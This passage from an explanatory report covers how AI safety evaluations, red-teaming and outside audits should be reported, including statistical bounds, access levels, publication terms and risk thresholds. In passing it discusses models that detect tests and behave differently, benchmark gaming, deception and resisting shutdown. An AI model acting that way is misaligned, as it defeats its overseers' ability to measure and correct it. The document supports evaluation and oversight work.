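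The calculation fails if the attempts are correlated. Suppose the 300 attempts are 30 ideas, each in ten slightly different versions. If all ten versions of an idea always succeed or fail together, the testers have run only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 10%. With a weaker correlation of 0.1 within each group, a standard correction divides the 300 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. That leaves the equivalent of about 158 independent attempts and a bound of roughly 2%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model that handles the dependence directly. Testers can't estimate the correlation from a run with no successes, so they have to assume a value, and they should publish it.

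Adaptive red-teaming makes the problem much worse. In Kaur's view, an expert who makes 100 attempts, each building on the last, has run one trial. A second independent trial would need a different person starting from scratch. If three experts each made 100 of the 300 attempts this way, they ran three trials, and the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. That bound may be too high, because the experts probably learned a good deal along the way and the formula doesn't account for it. If a report gives "300 attempts" without stating how many people made them and whether they worked separately, the bound could be 1% or 63%.

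Even 300 fully independent attempts measure only how often attempts like these succeed. A real attacker may have more skill or time, or know something the testers didn't. The bound doesn't apply to such an attacker, and more attempts by the same testers won't change that. Evidence that the testers can find a weakness when there is one would help. Kaur suggests a positive control, in which the team attacks a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, and the report gives the team's success rate on it.

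The team's success rate against acceptable systems matters just as much. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If a reader initially thinks a system is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable, one failed campaign should lower their estimate of the chance that it is unsafe to 10%. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable systems, the same failure should lower the estimate only to 40%, even though the success rate against unsafe systems is still 90%. The rate against acceptable systems is hard to measure, because someone must first establish that a system is acceptable. A failed campaign is even weaker evidence if the system can detect tests and behaves differently during them.

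A single success that other people can reproduce proves that the weakness exists, so it needs none of this arithmetic. *Comparison requires valid measurement* notes that much red-teaming aims only to find such examples, not to measure a rate. That is reasonable, but if a team looking for examples finds none, its report shouldn't present that result as a measurement.

### What the published guidelines require

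No single guideline covers all these fields. Feffer and colleagues offered the broadest list in 2024, a bank of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise. They also set a minimum for the report: the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set beforehand, the fixes that followed, and any other evaluations of the same system. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) mainly covers who should see what, with separate tiers of information for the public, trusted networks and the few parties who need it. Kaur's 22-field template is for red-team evaluations that found nothing.

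| Field | Feffer and colleagues, 2024 | Frontier Model Forum | Kaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm tested | Threat, and why it took priority over others | Research question public; full threat model for trusted networks | Named harm and threat |
| Testers | Selection, expertise, incentives, insiders and outsiders | Expertise and experience with the model | No field |
| Effort | Time, computing power, money, access to experts | Hours spent improving the model's performance, optional | Number of independent trials |
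| System | Version, safeguards, stage of development | Model name, unless it would point attackers to a weak model | Model; no field for safeguards |
| Success | Criteria set beforehand | Method of analysis | Exact count of harmful outcomes |
| Severity | No field | General risk level, before and after safeguards | No field |
| Failed attempts | No field | No separate field | Follow from the counts |
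| Fix and retest | Fix, person responsible, how to judge whether it works | Details of a flaw stay private until a fix or a set date | No field |

The 2024 questions are strongest on people and follow-up, but a developer could answer all of them without revealing how many attempts failed. Kaur's template would give a precise bound, but for a team the reader knows nothing about. Kaur also claims that laboratories already hold all the data the template needs, which seems optimistic given how hard some of the rates are to estimate. To do this well, a developer could answer the 2024 questions, add Kaur's counts and trial unit, and repeat the exercise for each deployment as GovAI recommends.

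The guidelines differ on secrecy. The forum would keep detailed threat models within trusted networks, whereas the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* encourages developers to state which attackers their safeguards are meant to stop. A report can follow both, since a line about the attacker's skill and budget reveals far less than a full threat model. The forum also reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. They have a good case, because a developer that finds nothing has few dangerous details to hide, and its readers have more reason to ask how hard the testers looked.

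In the UK institute's five-step procedure, developers state what the safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment, and then argue that the evidence and plan together are sufficient. Outsiders should either collect the evidence or assess it. A stated requirement gives the red team a specific claim to refute, which an exercise that sets out to "find problems" lacks. Reassessment matters because new jailbreaks can defeat safeguards that worked at release.

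Other official guidance covers reporting in less detail. Ofcom's four-step outline makes publishing the results optional. NIST's profile of generative AI risks, as quoted by the testing company Promptfoo, links the quality of a red team's results to the team's background and expertise, which is a reason for reports to describe the team. OWASP says it has since published a red-teaming manual with eight phases and a guide to choosing vendors.

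### Red-teaming by the public

Most red-teamers work for developers or at their invitation. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises from late 2024 that recruited more widely. The exercises were meant to fix two faults of in-house testing: the testers are too alike, and they look for harms the developer has defined rather than those users would name.

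The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the first exercise online in September and October 2024, as part of a NIST pilot. Any US resident aged 18 or over could join, and 457 people enrolled. They attacked three language models in three settings, trying to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, factual errors or nonsensical plans from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and television guide. The organisers then picked a smaller team from the 30 highest scorers for an in-person exercise at a security conference that October. This team worked in two groups and attacked products from four owners, looking for six categories of risk. They also judged whether the categories were useful for red-teaming. In the remaining exercise, the Singapore government and Humane Intelligence tested models for cultural bias in nine countries and languages.

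The paper's findings are qualitative. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that public exercises can produce meaningful results and that other countries could run them at scale. They add that the Singapore exercise yielded useful data for building benchmarks. Their short workshop paper describes how the organisers recruited testers in more detail than usual, but includes almost nothing about what the testers found. It gives no number of attempts, success rate, severity grades or fixes, and leaves the detailed results to a conference presentation. The number enrolled also doesn't show how many people took an active part. Severity grades would have been especially useful because a film spoiler and dangerous dietary advice both counted as violations.

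Members of the public who speak nine languages between them can notice insults and stereotypes that an English-speaking team would miss. Choosing the highest scorers for the next round produces a more skilled team but may lose some of the advantage of using the public, because people who are good at breaking a meal planner may not be typical of the people who use one. A report on such an exercise should therefore separate the open round's results from the selected team's.

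### The charge of security theatre

Critics suspect that much red-teaming is for show. In their 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues argued that presenting it as a solution to every safety concern "verges on security theater", meaning precautions that reassure people without protecting them much. They found that its purpose was often vague, its methods inconsistent and the follow-up unclear. All six exercises they reviewed turned up problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. They also feared that a company's own team would never recommend blocking a release, and that outsiders might do so but couldn't enforce it. Microsoft's red team, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), acknowledged "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current efforts work.

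None of the developers in the sample decided against release, which is suggestive but not conclusive. They may have fixed the problems well enough before release, though readers could not check. The sample is also small and covers models from 2023 and earlier. Feffer and colleagues say that in every case the red team found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They object to the claims companies base on red-teaming, but still want companies to do it alongside other tests.

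The best reply is to use the exercise to answer a definite question. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, and the developer puts that estimate into a model of the risk from misuse. Suppose the developer announces beforehand that it will delay release if a skilled tester can get through in under 40 hours. If a tester gets through in 15, the developer is committed to a delay, and anyone can see whether it keeps its word. If the testers still haven't got through after 400 hours, readers at least know how much work the safeguards withstood.

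This reply works only when the published report gives the scope and effort of the exercise and names a result that would have changed the decision. If a developer only states in a press release that "external experts red-teamed the model", it meets none of these conditions and the charge of theatre still applies. Effort estimates also have a weakness that better reporting can't remove. The 400 hours are the time the first person needs to defeat the safeguards. If that person shares a working method, the next attacker may need only minutes, so the risk model also has to include how quickly methods spread and how quickly the developer finds and blocks them.

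## What should a report disclose about the auditor, the access and the terms?

A report should disclose the assessor's ties to the developer, what the assessor had access to and whether the developer had to approve publication, because readers can't otherwise tell how much to trust the results. An outside assessor that has no ties to the developer, saw the developer's internal records and can publish whatever it finds deserves more trust than one that saw only what the developer sent, hopes for another invitation and needed approval to publish. This is true even if both ran the same tests on the same model and got the same results.

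Staufer and colleagues designed the audit card to disclose who carried out an audit, what access they had and on what terms. They reviewed 25 earlier papers for recommendations on what an evaluation report should contain, grouped these into six features, and refined the card after interviewing experts. An auditor can publish the card separately or add the same information to an existing report. Throughout, auditors should justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge limitations.

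### The six features of an audit card

*Auditor identity* means the auditors' expertise and background, including their record of earlier evaluations. If a team of software engineers reports that a model gives no useful help with growing a virus, readers may assume virologists made that judgement. Auditors concerned about privacy can give these details anonymously and in aggregate, for instance by stating that three of the five testers had worked in a virology laboratory.

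*Scope* covers what the auditors evaluated and why, including whether they tested the model alone or with its surrounding software, and whether they tested its abilities or its tendencies. The second distinction matters because a model that never lied during a test may still be able to lie well. Scope also includes an expiry condition. An audit from March is poor evidence about a model that the developer fine-tuned in April, but someone reading it in June may not know about the change. Staufer and colleagues therefore ask auditors to name the events that would make their findings obsolete, and to state whether they will repeat the evaluation.

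*Methodology* is the procedure and the reason its result supports the conclusion. The details depend on the type of test. STREAM and the red-teaming guidelines cover many of them. Suppose an auditor announces that a model passed a child-safety test but doesn't say that the test was a multiple-choice quiz about self-harm. A model could answer every question correctly and still respond badly to a distressed teenager at the end of a long conversation. Readers can't raise this objection if they don't know about the quiz.

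*Access and resources* means which parts of the system the auditors could examine, whether the safeguards were on, and how much time, computing power and money they had. An auditor could truthfully write "we found no dangerous ability" after two days with the public chatbot or two months with access to the model's internal workings, but the statement would be much weaker evidence in the first case.

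*Process integrity* concerns how the developer chose the auditor and who paid. A developer might ask five firms for proposals and hire the one with the easiest test. Even if that firm's report were accurate, it would give readers a more favorable impression than any of the other four would have.

*Review mechanisms* include independent checks of the auditors' methods, a contact address and a procedure for corrections. A single mistake in automatic grading can affect every number in a report, and if the report looks professional, readers may assume that someone checked for such mistakes. Staufer et al. accept reviewers who are colleagues of the auditors, provided the reviewers took no part in the evaluation.

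Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 for disclosure, on a scale from 0 to 2. Access averaged 0.35 and process integrity 0.15, the lowest of the six features. Developers wrote 13 of these reports about their own models, so there was often no outside auditor to choose or pay. The other seven came from outside evaluators (METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research), yet all seven scored zero for process integrity.

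As with STREAM, the scores measure only disclosure, so an auditor who explains why nobody reviewed the work can get full marks for review.

### Access and the four assurance levels

Evaluators usually describe access to a model by how much of its workings they can see. Evaluators with *black-box* access send requests and read the answers, as a customer would, while those with *white-box* access can examine the numbers inside the model and retrain it. Many arrangements fall in between, such as access to a version without safeguards or to the raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning text a model produces before its answer. That text might include a remark that the model is probably being tested, which an assessor who sees only the final answer would miss.

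A report should also disclose what access the auditor had to the company's documents and staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 report, lists what the reviewers had seen beyond the public text: five passages missing from the published version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers also try to mark each place where a conclusion relies on non-public evidence. This list lets readers judge how far METR depended on what Anthropic told it, which they couldn't do if METR had mentioned only "access to confidential information".

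A list of what an assessor saw leaves out what it asked to see and couldn't. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce can request more access during its pilot at OpenAI, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce plans to publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Other assessors could easily do the same, since a list of refusals need not reveal any secrets.

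*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading audits on such differences, using a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An *assurance level* expresses how much confidence an audit can give, based on its access, depth and duration.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly one system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI generally |
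| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | Recommended as the next step for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted, across the relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible, technically or organisationally |
| AAL-4 | Rule out deception by the company on anything significant | Not yet feasible, technically or organisationally |

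If a company gave its auditor a list of all the biology tests it ran, an auditor at AAL-1 would largely have to trust that the list was complete. An auditor at AAL-2 could compare it with internal records and ask the staff, but might well miss a test that someone at the company had deleted from the records and told the staff not to mention. Only an audit at AAL-4 could rule out such deception. If a report gives the audit's level, readers can therefore judge how much dishonesty the audit could have detected.

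Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company because a model can do harm before anyone outside has used it, for example if staff give it access to important systems or a thief copies it. They also warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as developers adjust their models. They would attach explicit conditions to each finding and withdraw it automatically once a condition no longer holds. This goes further than the audit card's expiry condition, which relies on readers to notice that the expiry event has happened.

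Some of the paper's nearly 50 contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work and influence if audits became normal. That is a reason to be cautious about the paper's view of how urgently the industry needs auditors. It hardly affects the case for grading audits, since a grade can also show that an audit was shallow.

### What financial auditors routinely state

Financial auditing has long had a standard way to disclose some of this information. An auditor's report on a company's accounts normally names the company, the people responsible for the accounts and the period they cover. It also identifies the accounting rules used as criteria and the professional standards the auditor followed, and includes a statement about the auditor's independence. These disclosures appear in the same few paragraphs every year, so even readers who have never heard of the auditor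 can find them.

The auditor also states whether it is giving *reasonable assurance* or *limited assurance*. For reasonable assurance, it gathers enough evidence to give a positive opinion, for example that the accounts give a true and fair view of the company's finances. This opinion expresses high confidence, but not certainty. For limited assurance, the auditor does much less work, mostly asking questions and analysing figures, and concludes only that nothing has come to its attention to suggest that the accounts are wrong. This wording is awkward, but it usefully reminds readers that the auditor made only limited checks.

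AI assessors could adopt the distinction straight away. METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers the August risk report, is a candidate for the weaker form. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and that their review was "relatively lightweight". Reviewers working on that basis can report whether they found faults in an argument, but they can't confirm that the facts in it are true.

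The criteria used in financial audits are harder to copy. An accountant can compare a company's treatment of a lease with a written rule. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no comparable rules exist for assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could verify or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing". She wants the evidence made public because people can't develop standards from judgements they can't examine.

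Brundage and colleagues argue that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential, and that laypeople would need experts to interpret them anyway. They therefore propose that auditors study the evidence in private and publish their conclusions and reasoning. Boards and sometimes regulators would receive the full report, and the public would receive a redacted version.

Which side is right depends on how well anyone knows what good evidence looks like. A competent auditor with access to the logs can establish whether a filter ran on all traffic between two dates, and readers lose little by not seeing the logs. But experts disagree about which tests would help show whether a model would resist being shut down. An auditor's confidential verdict on that question therefore depends heavily on the auditor's own views, which makes Cotra's argument stronger there. An audit report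 could accommodate both positions by separating claims the auditor checked against a fixed criterion from those that rest on the auditor's judgement, and publishing much more of the evidence for the latter.

### Who controls what assessors publish

*Publication terms* are a developer's agreed rights to review, redact or block what an outside assessor publishes. Developers have often kept a good deal of control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies then approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

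A veto gives the developer the most control. Anthropic could veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and its comments led to minor changes but no new conclusions.

If developers can veto reviews, that should affect how much weight readers give to the published ones, even if the veto is never used. Suppose assessors write ten reviews, five favourable and five critical, and developers block three of the critical ones. The public then sees seven reviews, five of them favourable, and everything in them may be true. A redaction at least leaves a gap that the assessor can point to, whereas readers may never find out that a vetoed review existed.

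In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports and said it normally redacts only confidential information.

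METR published its own proposal on 14 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced new terms the next day. Six METR employees would get company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can still require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can question them in public as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

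Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for assessors, and METR is in the tier that gets the most. Assessors in the middle tier receive less information than METR but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Anthropic told Reuters that new evaluators first have to learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. That is a fair reason for limiting access but a weaker one for requiring approval, since Anthropic could correct a newcomer's mistakes by publishing a reply. Until SecureBio moves up a tier, its reviews should state prominently that they needed Anthropic's approval.

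METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, three weeks after the announcement, covers another section of the August report. It opens with a statement that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", which is much broader than the "narrowly defined" redactions announced in October. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used this right and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. METR had been working on the review for months, so the two sides may have agreed its terms before the announcement. Readers should rely on the terms printed in a report rather than the developer's general announcement.

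The right to disclose redactions soon proved useful but limited. Alongside the review, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's warning that redactions had removed some of the findings that "most informed" its conclusions about risk. He adds that the missing material included the analysis of bottlenecks that could keep AI research from speeding up further. Readers know that this evidence exists and that METR found it important, but they have to take METR's word for what it shows.

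OpenAI announced its terms on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which introduced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The agreements differ, and the assessors have published the most detail about two of them.

| | Anthropic and METR, older terms | Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
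|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal version of the risk report | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Agreed claims, models and periods; six people for four months | A handful of models and selected evaluations; six weeks |
| Can the developer block publication? | Yes | No | No general veto disclosed | Results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Any part | Narrowly defined | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
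| What the assessor can disclose about redactions | That there were none | Their nature, and whether it thinks them justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Of the four, Anthropic's October terms give the assessor the most freedom. Apollo's ban on redacting a finding because it is unfavourable is a good rule, but it is hard to enforce because an embarrassing fact about an unreleased model is also confidential, and OpenAI can always cite confidentiality as its reason for redacting it. Apollo's best protection is probably its right to explain publicly how the limits affected its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls rights of this kind "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential.

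The restriction on Transluce is more serious because its public report can cover only released models, although it will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use. If it found that the internal model deceived people, OpenAI's leaders and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would learn of it, but the public would not. The committee receives the complete findings and can hear complaints about access or redactions, so the board gets an independent opinion. Readers should not take the public report as evidence about OpenAI's most advanced models.

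OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce states that its own access is not comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and the choice of assessors but concludes they don't meet Altman's commitment. He says they may still satisfy the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that OpenAI had also signed. OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

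### Money, jobs and the next invitation

An auditor's independence depends first on who pays it. Companies usually pay their own financial auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to keep the client happy. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships and call for urgent work on other ways to pay them. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* as an open letter in September 2026. Under these conditions, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings.

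Some assessors take no fee but still receive valuable help from AI companies. METR is funded mainly by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot. But OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs, and METR uses "significant free tokens" (free use of the companies' models) for its research as well as its evaluations. An assessor that had to pay for these itself might have to drop projects, so a report should give the approximate value of such help.

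Donors can have interests of their own. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many of the forum's members belong to one network of funders and staff, with close links to the AI industry and to charities in the effective altruism movement. Transluce will document its pilot using AEF-1, the forum's standard for third-party evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

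He is right that readers should know about such stakes, although it isn't obvious which way donors would influence a report. A donor with shares in a developer may prefer a mild report. But many donors in this field give because they fear a catastrophe, and an evaluator that depends on them may have reason to find danger. Disclosing only commercial interests would leave out this second influence.

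Equity is the simplest conflict to prohibit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold none in the company they assess. Personal ties are harder. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, who still works there, and leaves to found an evaluation organisation. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity to replace what he gave up. On Bak-Coleman's reading, AEF-1's employment check would miss the job offer, recent employment and past consulting.

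Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and assessors in either direction, and OpenAI's protocol for the pilots has provisions on conflicts of interest and cooling-off. A lifetime ban on such moves would be a mistake, because few people know how frontier models work and many of them learned it at a developer. A report could state how many of its authors worked for the developer in the past two years and whether any of them have discussed a job there since the assessment began.

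Goodfire's work with OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell an assessor from a supplier. The main audience for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may be excellent, but readers should treat it as help for OpenAI's researchers, not as an audit.

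Of the pressures on an assessor, disclosure can do least about the wish to be invited back. Even an assessor with no fee, shares or job offer from the developer needs its permission to do another assessment. Transluce, for example, plans to follow its pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, on terms still to be settled, so it may well be negotiating that assessment while writing its report on the pilot. Transluce told readers about the plan, and nothing suggests that it will soften its findings. But an assessor in this position could lose future access by being too critical, and Bak-Coleman doubts that a standard like AEF-1 can remove the incentive to hold back.

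UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has compared its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison fails on the main point, because Anthropic chooses its assessors, while a bank can't choose its inspectors or decline to have them back. OpenAI also chooses its assessors, and it approves the individual staff members whom Transluce sends. In October, the companies considered preventing leaks by barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would have made assessors even more dependent, because an organisation with staff inside only one company has more to lose if that company ends the arrangement.

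Finally, assessors learn a great deal from employees, who may know of problems that no document mentions. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. OpenAI's rules for Apollo are tighter. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can talk only to authorised employees selected by OpenAI, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to an NPR article carried by Boise State Public Radio. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

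Apollo also can't publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule is partly sensible, because employees can be mistaken and a formal statement makes OpenAI accountable for the claim. But it also gives OpenAI a say in whether Apollo can publish the claims OpenAI may least want to confirm. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions.

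Employees must also believe they can speak safely. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Assessors who report that "staff raised no concerns" should therefore also state how many employees they interviewed, who chose them, whether a company representative was present, and what protection the employees had if they criticised their employer.

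## How should a report state its risk thresholds?

An assessor with full access and the freedom to publish still can't check a verdict of "acceptable risk" unless the developer has stated a limit. AI developers mostly state their limits as capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, calls for stronger protections once a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. A risk threshold would instead state how likely an attack must be for the company to refuse to go ahead.

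Some older industries have numerical risk limits, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. AI companies did not seem to have clear limits of this kind when the paper was written, although a company that releases a model always accepts some risk, even if no one has quantified it. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the commitment let them define those thresholds by model capabilities instead of estimates of risk.

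### How a capability threshold can stand in for a risk threshold

In the earlier example, ten groups a year try to build a pathogen. If the developer will let a release add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most about 1 in 10,000. The developer's experts judge which ability would help a group that much, perhaps guiding a team with undergraduate training through growing a virus, and make that the capability threshold. Staff can then test each new model for that ability instead of estimating the chance of an attack each time.

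A capability threshold can replace a risk limit only while the assumptions connecting them hold. If 100 groups a year start trying, a model just below the capability threshold could add about one percentage point to the risk, ten times the limit, and would still pass the test. A report that uses a capability threshold should also give the risk limit behind it, the assumptions that connect the two, and the date when someone last checked those assumptions.

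Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for setting risk thresholds. A limit on harm can reflect what society worries about, and using the same limit for different dangers helps a company spend its safety budget consistently. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for staff to talk themselves into accepting whatever risk they find, and gives them a reason to act on their risk estimates. A risk threshold also leaves open how to reduce the risk, so the company doesn't commit too early to safeguards that may turn out to be wrong.

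However, they acknowledge that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. A general-purpose model has so many good and bad uses that the total harm is hard to estimate. A company that must stay below a risk threshold also has an incentive to produce a low estimate, and choosing the threshold involves difficult trade-offs between harms, benefits and the cost of safeguards.

Two of these objections apply almost as well to capability thresholds. A company that wants a low test score can put little effort into elicitation. A company that chooses a capability level has also made the trade-offs, but without showing them. The unreliability of the estimates is a more serious problem. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100, a company could be far above its limit while believing it was safely below.

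Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Risk estimates could also inform a decision directly, but shouldn't settle it alone until they become more reliable. US nuclear regulators also use risk thresholds indirectly, to work out which safety measures are adequate. Koessler and colleagues give less weight to *compute thresholds*, which are based on the number of calculations used to train a model, such as the 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act. Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, so they would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look.

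Under the proposal, a capability threshold derived from a bad estimate will still be in the wrong place. But the company would make that estimate before it had a finished model to sell, and outsiders could examine the reasoning before any release depended on it. That is a substantial improvement, provided the company publishes the reasoning.

### What a reader needs in order to check a threshold

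To check whether a model has crossed a threshold, a reader needs to know the harm, who might cause it, the baseline for comparison, the measured indicator, the value that triggers action, the margin for error and who declares that the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's threshold for *novel* chemical and biological weapons, revised in May 2026, specifies about half of these.

| Element | Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons |
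|---|---|
| Harm | Weapons that could cause events as bad as COVID-19 or worse |
| Actor | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programmes |
| Baseline | What the team could do with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Indicator | Whether the model can "functionally substitute" for one of a small number (for example, hundreds) of world-leading specialists; no test named |
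| Value that triggers action | None |
| Margin for error | None |
| Who declares a crossing | Anthropic, in a risk report that its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve |

Comparing every model with a fixed 2023 baseline is a strength, because with a moving baseline the total risk can grow a great deal without any model crossing a threshold. Each company's release makes the next one look less dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two moving baselines. Meta's framework counts only models that would "uniquely enable" a threat, and Google DeepMind compares models with those that are "widely available".

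The lower half of the table is weaker because two competent biologists could agree on everything a model did in testing and still disagree about whether it could replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic would have to name a task, a score and a grading method before an outsider could repeat the judgement.

Safety margins are hard to set. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a sixfold "scaling buffer" to keep some distance between a tested model and the dangerous level. A year later, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer and could not confidently predict the buffer with its techniques. It then replaced the fixed figure with informal estimates of how much a model would improve with further development.

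A margin based on the uncertainty of a test is easier to apply. In Anthropic's weapons-planning trial, the model group's score was below the threshold, but the top of its interval was above it. A rule to act when the top of the interval reaches the threshold would have triggered the stronger safeguards straight away. Such a rule also gives developers a reason to run larger trials, because these narrow the interval and make a false alarm less likely.

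### A worked example: "double the rate of progress"

Anthropic has added more numbers to its threshold for automated AI research. The wording below comes from version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still quoted it as the policy on 12 November, though UA.News (*Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*) reports that Anthropic is considering an update.

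The threshold can be crossed in two ways. Models could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive costs, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. Or Anthropic could "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities. The doubling counts only if automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

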